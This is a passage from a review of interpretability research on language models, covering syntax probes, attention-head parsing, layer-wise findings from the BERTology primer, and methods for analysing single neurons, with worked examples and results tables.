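They trained two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, on ordinary sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The perceptron probe learns distances that yield the correct tree but need not match the exact number of links. It found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer links in the nonsense sentences, though with BERT it was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline of static embeddings with word positions. The structural probe's score is the correlation between true and predicted distances. Its lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell from 0.078 to 0.037 for BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 for RoBERTa. With GPT-2, the probe did slightly worse than linking each word to its neighbour (0.580 against 0.584).

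Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's experiment establishes that these probes use clues from meaning, so their usual scores do not measure syntax alone. They do not conclude that the models lack syntax. The drop may have occurred because the probes had never seen nonsense in training, as there were too few invented words to train them on it. The strange words may also have made the sentences harder for the models to process.

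The paper adds that undirected trees without labels are a very simplified version of syntax. A five-word sentence has only $5^3 = 125$ such trees, and some shapes are much more common than others. Adding directions and UD's 36 labels raises the number of possible trees to just over a billion.

### Trees from masked words

Some researchers tried to avoid given labels. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, used BERT's own training task, predicting hidden words, to measure how strongly each word affects another. For the effect of "closed" on "Sunday" in "It closed on Sunday", the procedure is:

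1. Mask "Sunday" and record BERT's final vector at that position.
2. Mask "closed" as well and record the vector at the same position again.
3. Compute the distance between the two vectors. A large distance means that "closed" matters a lot for predicting "Sunday".

Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of effects, from which a standard parsing algorithm builds a tree. The method trains no probe, but it still uses some annotation, because Wu and colleagues gave it and the baselines the correct root of each sentence.

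On one set of 1,000 English sentences, the trees matched 41.7% of the heads in the UD annotation. Always choosing the next word as the head matched 35.0%, and trees produced by the same method from an untrained BERT matched 10.2%. When direction was ignored, the trees matched 52.1% of the links, compared with 39.9% for the next-word rule. Some of the mismatches were defensible. In "It closed on Sunday", the method made "on" the head of "Sunday", whereas UD does the opposite. SUD and UD differ on this same choice, and here the tree from BERT agrees with SUD, contrary to the general trend in the structural probe's results.

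Wu and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned a syntax of its own. When reviewers called the scores underwhelming, Wu and colleagues replied that a method that does not learn from human-designed syntax is not guaranteed to match it closely. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since a poor match could equally mean that the effects between words reflect something other than syntax, such as which words often occur together.

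They therefore also tested whether the trees were useful for judging the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or restaurant, such as the salads in "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great". They gave a network the distances between words in a tree as extra information.

| Source of the distances | Laptop reviews, accuracy (%) | Restaurant reviews, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trees from BERT | 75.99 | 81.21 |
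| Trees from a trained parser | 76.08 | 80.98 |
| Chains of neighbouring words | 74.39 | 80.82 |
| Word positions, no tree | 75.23 | 81.12 |

BERT's trees did about as well as the parser's. But on the restaurant data they beat plain word positions by only 0.09 points, so the task barely distinguishes a good tree from no tree.

### Categories that the probe finds itself

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, reduced the labels to yes or no. In their method, *latent subclass learning*, a probe might learn whether a phrase is a named entity without being told that some entities are people and others are dates. Inside the probe, however, are 32 unnamed classes:

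$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sigma\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}\right) = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}$$

$W_i x$ is the score of class $i$ for the input $x$, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. One high score is enough for a "yes", so different classes can specialise in different kinds of entity. Two extra terms in the training objective encourage the probe to use many classes overall but to assign each example clearly to one. After training, the researchers put each example in its highest-scoring class and compare the classes with the standard labels.

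Some familiar categories emerged, including a clear class of people in ELMo's vectors and a fairly clear class of dates in BERT's. Both models also separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones. They grouped small cardinal numbers with ordinals such as "third", whereas the standard annotation separates cardinals from ordinals.

The overall match with the standard labels was modest. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is a perfect match. A score is high only if each class contains mostly one label and each label falls mostly in one class.

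| Task | BERT's static embeddings | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dependency labels | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Phrase types | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Semantic roles | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

By this measure, the contextual models did no better than static embeddings on phrase types and semantic roles. On another measure, which corrects for chance, the static embeddings scored close to zero. The probe also tended to split PropBank's main semantic roles into finer groups. PropBank's numbered roles mean different things for different verbs, so the finer groups may be closer to a scheme such as FrameNet, but Michael and colleagues left that comparison to later work.

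Belinkov describes this study as an isolated effort to avoid predefined properties, and it only partly succeeds. Annotators still decided what counts as a named entity, and Michael and colleagues tuned the two additional terms for agreement with the standard labels. A familiar class that emerges this way is still stronger evidence than a successful ordinary probe, because this probe was not trained on the label for that class. The absence of such a class proves little, because the method can miss existing structure, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

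### What a match or a mismatch proves

Kulmizev and Nivre question whether a probe's accurate recovery of UD trees shows that the model knows syntax, or that it represents syntax as UD does. Other plausible trees might be just as easy to recover, and a probe may succeed even if the model encodes very little syntax. They cite a 2021 study by Sinha and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa models on text with scrambled word order. A dependency probe could still recover trees with considerable accuracy, even from a baseline model trained on individually resampled words.

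They are equally cautious about failures. One positive result, correctly interpreted, can show that a model *can* learn some aspect of syntax, but no number of negative results can show that it cannot. A model may also ignore one signal of structure and use another. Most English speakers, for example, could work out who is chasing whom in "chases the cats the dog" despite the word order, because "chases" agrees only with "the dog".

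The practical argument for established categories is that people understand them. Michael and colleagues hold that no categories are correct for describing a model's internal organisation, but they use PropBank and UD for comparison for this reason. Without such labels, their class of dates would be only a numbered cluster. Kulmizev and Nivre would prefer methods that assume no particular scheme, other things being equal, but they accept that methods tied to a scheme can give results that scheme-independent methods cannot.

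This is a good reason to use familiar categories for description, but it does not show that the model uses them. Showing that would require an intervention for which the two schemes predict different effects, and neither comparison of schemes included one. Perturbed masking comes closer because it measures effects on the vectors BERT uses to make predictions, but it changes the input rather than the structure.

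Baroni (2021), in *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing*, proposes treating networks as linguistic theories. An untrained architecture would be a general theory that defines a space of possible grammars, and a network trained on English would be a grammar of English that predicts which sentences speakers find acceptable. On this view, a network whose internal structure differs from Universal Dependencies is a rival analysis, and linguists should judge it by its predictions.

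Baroni argues that network architectures have strong built-in biases, whereas many researchers had treated networks as blank slates whose success would show that children need no inborn grammar. Baroni cites an experiment in which Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained networks on four examples, such as "aabaa → b", that fit both a rule of outputting the middle letter and a rule of outputting the third. Given a longer string, transformers and LSTMs with attention strongly tended to output the middle letter, while convolutional networks and LSTMs without attention tended to output the third.

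Baroni admits that the proposal faces obstacles. Researchers rarely give a linguistic reason for studying a particular architecture. Of the 13 relevant papers at the 2018 BlackboxNLP workshop, 12 were about LSTMs. All nine in 2020 were about transformers, and none of those nine gave a linguistic reason for the choice. Most studies also check whether a network reproduces known patterns, but a good theory should predict new ones.

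Theoretical linguists had paid little attention to deep learning. In May 2021, Baroni checked the 514 citations of the 2016 agreement study by Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg and found six from theoretical linguistics, three of them opinion pieces. None of 37 recent papers from a linguistics preprint archive cited any work on deep learning. There has been some engagement since. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) cites Baroni's chapter alongside work on syntactic theory and recurrent networks. The same issue of the *Italian Journal of Linguistics* includes an article by Miriam Butt on language models and Lexical Functional Grammar, a formalism that, unlike UD or SUD, represents surface form and grammatical function in separate structures.

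## What the BERTology primer concluded, and from what evidence

By 2020, researchers had studied BERT with different annotation schemes, different probes and vectors from different layers. In their primer, Rogers and colleagues grouped about 150 of these studies by topic, stated general conclusions in bold type and cited the studies for and against each one. They do not describe how they searched for studies or combine the results into an average effect. A bold sentence may therefore rest on one experiment or several, and readers have to check the citations to find out which.

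### Syntax in the middle layers

The primer's most confident conclusion about layers is that there is "a wide consensus" that syntactic information is most prominent in the middle ones. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe recovered the depth of words in the syntactic tree best from layers 6 to 9 of 12 in BERT-base and layers 14 to 19 of 24 in BERT-large. Goldberg got the best results on subject-verb agreement around layers 8 and 9. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) reported that scores on syntactic probing tasks peaked near the middle layers. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) covered 17 probing tasks on several models, and the middle layers of transformers generally did best.

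Similar results from such different methods give the conclusion some support, because a flaw in the structural probe would not affect a test of verb agreement. But "middle" is a loose term when it includes layer 9 of 12, and the differences between layers can be small. In Liu and colleagues' tests of BERT-base, a probe for dependency labels scored 95.90% on layer 8, its best layer, and 94.79% on the last.

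### The pipeline claim

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, assigned semantic roles and worked out which expressions referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that information for these steps appears in BERT's layers in roughly the same order.

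"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" used eight labelling tasks. In each, the probe received only the vectors of the words to be labelled, such as a verb and its possible object, so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. The paper then located each task among BERT's layers in two ways.

The first measure, like Kuznetsov and Gurevych's, relies on the weights $s_\ell$ that a probe learns for the layers. The *centre of gravity* is the average layer number under these weights:

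$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

For the second measure, they trained a series of probes, each of which could use one more layer than the one before. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement from adding layer $\ell$, the *expected layer* is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

If the score is 80 with the input embeddings alone, 88 with layer 1 added and 90 with layer 2 added, the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 1.2. This is roughly the layer at which an average example becomes solvable, excluding examples solvable from the embeddings alone.

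By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Syntactic tasks tended to draw on a few layers, while the weights for some semantic tasks were spread almost evenly over the network. But the measures pointed to different layers of BERT-large, with most of the improvement coming in layers 1 to 7 and the learned weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow clues are enough for many examples and that harder ones need later layers.

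The order also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", for example, the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then relabelled it as an organisation (a sports team) after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". The decision about its semantic role therefore came before the final decision about the name, contrary to the pipeline order.

The word "pipeline" also implies more than these measures can show. In the older software, the parser worked from the tagger's output, so a wrong tag could cause a wrong parse. Tenney and colleagues measured at which layers a probe can decode each kind of information, but did not test whether BERT uses one kind to compute the next.

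Niu and colleagues argued in 2022 that the evidence for such a separation between layers was inconclusive. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of research on syntax in transformers, cites Niu and colleagues for the view that representations change gradually with depth and that the stages overlap.

### Do BERT's early layers know about phrases?

The primer reports conflicting evidence about which layers encode parts of speech and chunks, which are short phrases such as "the black cat". Tenney and colleagues placed basic syntax early in the network, and Jawahar and colleagues found chunks mainly in the lower layers. Liu and colleagues got their best results for both properties in the middle layers. The primer notes that the three studies used different sets of tasks.

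That cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the studies took their chunks from the same dataset and tested versions of BERT-base. Their measurement methods differed. Jawahar and colleagues sorted the vectors of 3,000 chunks and 500 other word sequences into ten clusters without using the labels, then compared the clusters with the chunk types. The agreement, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.38 in layer 1 to 0.19 in layer 12. Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe on the labels, and its score rose from 75.56 in layer 1 to 92.64 in layer 7.

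Both results can be right. Clustering picks up whatever dominates the distances between vectors, while a trained probe can find a direction that hardly affects those distances. In the lower layers, word identity probably dominates. It is a good clue to chunk type, since a chunk that starts with "the" is nearly always a noun phrase. Higher layers may represent chunks more accurately but also contain a lot of other information that influences the clusters.

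The disagreement with Tenney and colleagues has a similar cause. The table gives Liu and colleagues' scores for BERT-base. The last column applies the expected-layer formula to these scores up to the best layer. This is a simplification, because each of Liu and colleagues' probes used a single layer.

| Task | Input embeddings | Layer 2 | Best layer | Layer 12 | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
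| Part of speech | 89.99 | 95.76 | 96.95 (layer 6) | 96.09 | 1.8 |
| Chunking | 69.86 | 86.64 | 92.64 (layer 7) | 89.38 | 2.4 |
| Dependency labels | 83.47 | 91.90 | 95.90 (layer 8) | 94.79 | 2.6 |
| Coreference | 74.93 | 75.19 | 76.88 (layer 11) | 76.78 | 5.5 |

Part of speech is therefore "early" when judged by where most of the improvement occurs, and "middle" when judged by the highest-scoring layer. The order of the tasks is the same by both measures and matches the pipeline. The primer describes Liu and colleagues' result as the opposite of the other two, which is true only of the location of the peak. Coreference's position is uncertain in BERT-base, where the total improvement is less than two points, but in BERT-large the score rises from 73.75 to 81.14 and peaks at layer 21 of 24.

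Liu and colleagues thought the upper layers probably contain some semantic information because it happens to help predict words, rather than because those layers exist to represent meaning.

### The ordering from surface to meaning

Jawahar and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme, with surface features in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They ran the ten sentence-level tasks of Conneau and colleagues on the CLS token's vector at every layer of BERT-base.

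| Group | Task | Best layer | Score there (%) | Score at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Surface | Which word is present | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| Syntax | Tree depth | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Syntax | Phrases at the top of the tree | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Syntax | Swapped neighbouring words | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Meaning | Number of the subject | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
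| Meaning | Number of the object | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Meaning | Tense of the main verb | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Meaning | Swapped clauses | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Meaning | Replaced noun or verb | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

Rogers and colleagues call the conclusion surprising because only one semantic task did best at the last layer, while three others peaked around the middle and then declined. The table supports their view, since the best layers average 7.3 for syntax and 8.6 for meaning, a small gap with a lot of overlap.

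Some of the overlap, though, comes from how the tasks are labelled. Subject number is classed as meaning, but verb agreement, a standard test of syntax, depends on it. If the two number tasks move to the syntax group, the averages become 7.0 and 10.0, which fits the proposed ordering much better. Jawahar and colleagues also report each layer's lead over the same layer of an untrained BERT. By that measure, the best layer for subject number moves from 6 to 9, and the best layer for object number moves from 7 to 1. The evidence that surface features come first is much stronger than the evidence that syntax comes before meaning.

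### What single attention heads track

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a simple parser that links each word to the one with the highest attention weight. They tested the heads on English news text and compared the best head for each grammatical relation with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right.

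| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Fixed-distance rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | *the* cat | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | chased the *cat* | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* chased | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Object of a preposition | from the *room* | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun before a noun | *film* review | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | the *dog* chased | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations | | 34.5 | 26.3 |

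With so many heads to choose from, one could easily beat the rule by a fraction of a point, as happened with nouns before nouns. But luck cannot explain a lead of 47 points on direct objects. Nobody trained these heads to find objects, and the method adds no classifier that could have learned the task. For the sentence as a whole, though, the best head was only 8 points better than always choosing the next word.

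Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, used Universal Dependencies and reached the same overall conclusion for BERT and RoBERTa: some heads tracked particular relations, but none parsed whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline. According to the primer, the two studies agree about objects but differ on subjects, adverbs and adjectives. It is hard to say why, since they used different annotation schemes and methods.

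A syntax tree could still be spread over many attention heads. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to combine the attention weights of all heads, using static word embeddings to help it choose between them. It linked 77% of words to the correct parent in the tree, though the probe may have learned some of the syntax itself.

In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues, who included all three of the primer's authors, sorted attention maps by visual pattern. In versions of BERT fine-tuned for different language tasks, fewer than half the heads had the irregular pattern that might reflect grammar or meaning. Many of the others attended mainly to punctuation and the special tokens CLS and SEP. Rogers and colleagues conclude in the primer that most heads do not directly encode any non-trivial linguistic information.

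This need not conflict with the results on individual relations, because a head may have a specialised function that it rarely performs. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to SEP to do nothing when its function does not apply. In layers 6 to 10, SEP received over half of all attention, yet small changes in this attention had little effect on BERT's predictions. A head that specialises in a rare relation could therefore seem to attend only to SEP on most inputs, and a count based on overall patterns might miss it.

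### Pruning as a method of analysis

Pruning removes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller and faster. Researchers can also use it for analysis, reasoning that if a pruned network still works, whatever remains must be useful. Michel and colleagues reduced most of BERT's layers to a single head each, and Gordon and colleagues removed 30 to 40% of the weights without affecting performance on later tasks.

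In 2019, Voita and colleagues identified the functions of heads in a translation model and then pruned it. The heads that tracked syntax or relative position were removed last, which suggests that heads with recognisable functions contribute most to the model's performance. In 2020, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky pruned BERT first, removing the parts with the lowest estimated importance for a task, and then examined the remaining heads. Some of those heads did not have potentially linguistic patterns.

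The results differ even before pruning. Voita and colleagues classed most heads as syntactic, whereas Prasanna and colleagues found that most had no potentially interesting pattern. The two groups studied different models, trained for different purposes, and used different criteria for what a head does. Rogers and colleagues rightly call the evidence inconclusive for this reason, although two of them co-wrote one of the competing studies.

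The primer also raises a more general problem, which is that removing a head assumes the knowledge in question is located in that head. Removal may damage many functions at once if the knowledge is spread over the network, or change nothing if another head holds a copy. The possibility of a copy undermines one of the primer's own examples. Kovaleva and colleagues had found heads that seemed to encode semantic roles and could disable them without harming performance on later tasks. The primer takes this to suggest that BERT does not use the knowledge, but performance may also have held up because another head had a copy or because the tasks did not require it.

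### How far to trust the synthesis

The primer warns that different probing methods can lead to contradictory conclusions, so a single test, which is all most studies used, is not enough. In Htut and colleagues' experiments, for instance, RoBERTa did worse than BERT with one method of extracting trees and better with another.

Subject-verb agreement is another example. The primer cites Goldberg for the finding that BERT's own predictions respect agreement even when distracting words separate the subject and verb. Jawahar and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the vector of the masked verb. When four nouns of the wrong number came between the subject and verb, the classifier scored at most 48.85% on any layer, below the 50% expected by chance. The classifier may have learned a shortcut from easier sentences, so this result on its own could mislead a reader into thinking BERT was bad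 at agreement.

The primer also overstates a few of its sources' findings. It describes one head as matching a rule-based system at coreference, but the head found the right antecedent 65% of the time and the rule-based system 69%. In a passage on harmful layers, it mentions that adding some layers lowered the scores of Tenney and colleagues' probes. Tenney and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting by the probe, so it is not evidence that the layers harm BERT.

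These errors are small for a survey of this size, and the primer reports conflicting findings unusually openly. Its main weakness is that it counts findings without weighing them. A pooled estimate would have been hard to produce in 2020, since a clustering score, an attention weight and a probe's accuracy have no common scale. Still, a table listing each study's model, dataset, method, baseline and best layer would have shown that much of the conflict over chunks comes from the choice of measure.

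Graichen and colleagues reviewed research on syntax in language models. They used stated criteria to search for studies published up to July 2025, kept 337 articles and recorded 32 features of each. Of the 56 probing studies that named the most informative layers, the largest group named the middle ones, which supports the primer, though studies draw the line between "middle" and "upper" differently. The review also found that 85% of 147 probing studies reported recovering syntactic information, but publication bias may inflate this figure.

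Even this review mostly counts the successes that studies report for themselves. Graichen and colleagues used a statistical model to pool accuracy scores from behavioural tests, but once they had sorted the studies of internal mechanisms by method and phenomenon, these were too few and too varied to pool. English was the only language covered in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results. Where many of these studies agree, they are strong evidence about BERT and English, but not necessarily about other models or languages.

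### Four directions, and what has become of them

Rogers and colleagues end with four directions for research:

- **Benchmarks that require verbal reasoning.** BERT had done well on several tests by using shortcuts in the data. The primer doubts that harder datasets will appear unless the field values them as highly as new models.
- **Benchmarks for the full range of linguistic competence.** These should measure how sensitive a model is to changes in the input as well as how many errors it makes.
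- **Methods for teaching reasoning.** The primer cites a proposal by Richardson and colleagues for teaching BERT to handle quantifiers, conditionals and comparisons.
- **Learning what happens at inference time.** This means finding out which knowledge a model uses when it makes a prediction, for example by amnesic probing or pruning.

Progress in reasoning has made one of the primer's boldest claims, that BERT cannot reason from its knowledge of the world, obsolete as a description of language models. In the experiments of Forbes and colleagues, BERT could tell that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer that houses are bigger than people. Other studies found that BERT's performance fell as the number of inference steps grew. The leading models of 2026 handle such inferences easily and carry out much longer chains of reasoning. The trouble that BERT and similar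 models had with addition and decimal numbers is likewise weak evidence about today's systems.

Some other findings depend on BERT's design, so they cannot carry over directly to other models. The SEP token is part of BERT's input format, and the final layers specialise in predicting hidden words because BERT was trained to do that. A model that predicts the next word may have comparable features, but separate experiments would be needed to find out.

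The fourth direction has advanced more slowly. In Graichen and colleagues' collection, only 19% of the studies used interventions. Probing studies of models that read in both directions, as BERT does, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. The review links this drop to Belinkov's criticism of the method, but it probably also happened because interest shifted to models that predict the next word.

### Layers in newer models

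The idea that syntax comes before meaning has persisted in research on models after BERT. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) describe an emerging consensus that large language models analyse syntax in their deep layers and then process meaning. They partly confirm this using geometric methods rather than the usual probes.

Other recent work gives less reason to rely on the probing scores of individual layers or models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probing results with targeted tests of English syntax in 32 open-weight models. The syntactic information that probing found did not predict how well a model did on the tests. Because the study compared models, it does not show whether any one of them uses the information, but it weakens the case for treating a higher probing score as a sign of better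 grammar.

*Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) examines how two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, separate idiomatic from conventional sentences. For each dimension of the vectors at each layer, it computes Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. It reports an average of 1.94 for Llama and a maximum of 1.24 for Gemma, and concludes that Llama has learned much more robust representations of the distinction. A large d means a dimension separates these particular sentences well, but the separation could also reflect differences in vocabulary or length between the two groups.

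## Analysis of single neurons

Most of the probes described so far took a whole vector as input, such as the 768 numbers that BERT-base computes for a word at each layer. A good score does not show whether the information about a property is in three of those numbers or in all of them. Sajjad and colleagues call work on whole vectors *representation analysis*, because it measures how much a model encodes, and distinguish it from *neuron analysis*, which studies how the information is arranged. If a few neurons hold the information about gender, developers might correct a biased translation by changing only those neurons. They could also delete useless neurons to make a model faster.

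### Definitions and a scheme for comparing methods

A *concept*, in the survey's loose definition, is a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed", gerunds or names of cities. A *focused neuron* represents a single concept by itself, while *group neurons* represent a concept only in combination. Researchers may have one of three objectives:

- to rank neurons by their relevance to a given concept
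- to find the concepts that a given neuron represents
- to find neurons within a given set that encode similar information.

Sajjad and colleagues sort the methods into five families. In *visualization*, a person looks at a neuron's activity over some text, usually as a heatmap. *Corpus-based* methods match a neuron's activity with the places where a concept occurs. *Probing-based* methods train a classifier and work out which neurons it relies on. *Causation-based* methods measure a neuron's effect on the model's prediction. The *miscellaneous* family includes generating text that activates a neuron, clustering neurons, and comparing neurons across models.

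The survey compares methods by seven attributes, shown in the columns after the first in this selection. Global methods describe a neuron's role over many examples, and local methods describe its role in a single example.

| Method | Scope | Input | Output | Scalability | Needs a person | Needs labels | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualization | Local | Neuron | Concept | Low | Yes | No | No |
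| Top-activating examples | Global | Neuron | Concept | Low | Yes | No | No |
| Mask overlap | Global | Concept | Neurons | High | No | Yes | No |
| Linear and Gaussian probes | Global | Concept | Neurons | High | No | Yes | No |
| Ablation | Both | Concept or class | Neurons | Medium | No | No | Yes |
| Attribution of facts | Local | Concept or class | Neurons | High | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison across models | Global | Neurons | Neurons | High | Yes | No | No |

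The "no" under labels for ablation and attribution is not quite accurate, because both methods need test items with known right answers, such as the correct verb form or the capital of Ireland.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

The simplest corpus-based method is to collect the passages that most activate a neuron. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi did this in 2017 for a network trained on images and their captions. They took the 20 five-word passages with the highest activation for each neuron and named the common theme by hand. One neuron responded to electronics such as cameras and laptops, another to salad ingredients.

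Finding a theme in the examples that activate a neuron most takes a lot of work, and the theme depends on what is in the corpus. Poerner, Roth and Schütze instead generated new text to maximise a neuron's activation and found that an apparent "horse racing" neuron responded to racing in general. But generated text is often nonsensical and hard to interpret. A list of top examples also leaves out everything the neuron does at moderate levels of activation.

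Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the search for a description. They turn a neuron's activations into a *mask*, with a 1 for every input on which the neuron is active and a 0 for the rest. Each concept gets a mask too, with a 1 wherever it occurs. The match between them is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{inputs where the neuron is active and the concept occurs}}{\text{inputs where at least one of the two is the case}}$$

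Here is the calculation on ten invented sentences, counting the neuron as active if its value is above zero:

| Sentence | Activation | Active | "eating" | "sleeping" | "nobody" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man is eating lunch | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The girls are eating outside | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A dog is sleeping | 3.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A woman rides a bike | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The boy is sleeping on a bench | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
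| Two men play chess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The team wins the game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A child is sitting down | 1.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody is eating | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People cross the street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is active and "eating" is present in two sentences, and at least one of these is true in six, so the IoU is 2/6 = 0.33. For "sleeping" it is 2/5 = 0.40. The formula "eating OR sleeping" has a higher IoU, 4/6 = 0.67, and "(eating OR sleeping) AND NOT nobody" reaches 4/5 = 0.80. Mu and Andreas build such formulas by keeping the ten best at each stage and extending them with another concept. They start from a neuron and look for the formula that fits it, although the survey lists the method as starting from a concept.

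They applied the method to an LSTM model for natural language inference. One neuron responded mainly to "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the second sentence, words that often go with the answer "contradiction". Another was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second. Neurons that the formulas described well tended to be active on inputs where the model was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.60. Inference is too complex for simple rules about words, so a neuron that such a rule describes well probably reflects a shortcut.

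The formula for the "eating, sitting or sleeping" neuron had an IoU of only 0.239, meaning that the formula and the neuron agree on less than a quarter of the inputs that either one selects. A high IoU can also be uninformative. The highest in the same set of examples, 0.586, belonged to a neuron that Mu and Andreas label "unclear". Its formula requires little more than a noun in the first sentence and the absence of three words from the second, which fits most sentence pairs. The mask treats activations of 0.8 and 3.0 as equal, and the method examines each neuron separately, so it cannot find groups of neurons. The search keeps only ten formulas at a time, so it may miss the best one, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out for image models.

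### Ranking neurons with a probe

A linear probe multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers can therefore rank neurons by the size of their weights. The ranking depends on the *penalty*, a term that discourages large weights during training:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

With only the $\lambda_1$ term this is an L1 penalty, with only the $\lambda_2$ term an L2 penalty, and with both an *elastic net*.

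Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe's weights on them must sum to 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical predictions. The L1 penalty is 1 for both, so the probe may put all the weight on one neuron and leave the other at the bottom of the ranking. The L2 penalty is 1 for the uneven split but 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the even one, so the probe shares the weight. L1 pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to exactly zero, whereas L2 leaves many small weights, because the square of a small weight adds very little to the penalty. L1 is therefore suited to finding a few focused neurons and L2 to finding groups. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used the elastic net to get both effects, though Sajjad and colleagues note that nobody had tested how well it handles groups.

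The weights also depend on the scale of each neuron's values. A neuron whose values are a tenth as large needs ten times the weight for the same effect, so researchers should rescale all neurons first. Like any probe, this one needs labelled data. It may also memorise words, so some studies of neurons added control tasks.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell proposed a Gaussian probe in 2020. For each label, such as singular or plural, they fit a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors with that label. The probe assigns a new vector the label under which it is most likely. The distribution over any subset of neurons follows from the full one, so they can test subsets without retraining. They choose the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to it, and so on. This greedy search can miss neurons that are useful only together, and the probe fails where activations are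 far from a normal distribution.

### Two units for grammatical number

In *ablation*, researchers set a neuron to zero and see how the output changes. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ablated each of the 1,300 units of an LSTM in turn and tested whether it still preferred the correct verb form. Only two units had a drastic effect, unit 988 for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones.

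| Example | Full model (%) | After ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 (unit 988) |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 (unit 776) |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 (unit 776) |
| the boy greets | 100 | Less than 10 points lower |

Each type had 600 sentences, and guessing would score 50%. Ablating one of the LSTM's 1,300 units reduced it roughly to guessing when a noun of the other number came between subject and verb. Without such a noun, the damage was smaller but sometimes still clear. For example, ablating unit 988 lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 82% on sentences like "the boy openly and deliberately greets". Only the easiest sentences, with at most two adverbs before the verb and no "and" joining them, always lost less than 10 points.

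Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the number units keep their content. An LSTM unit updates its memory $C$ as follows:

$$C_t = f_t\, C_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{C}_t$$

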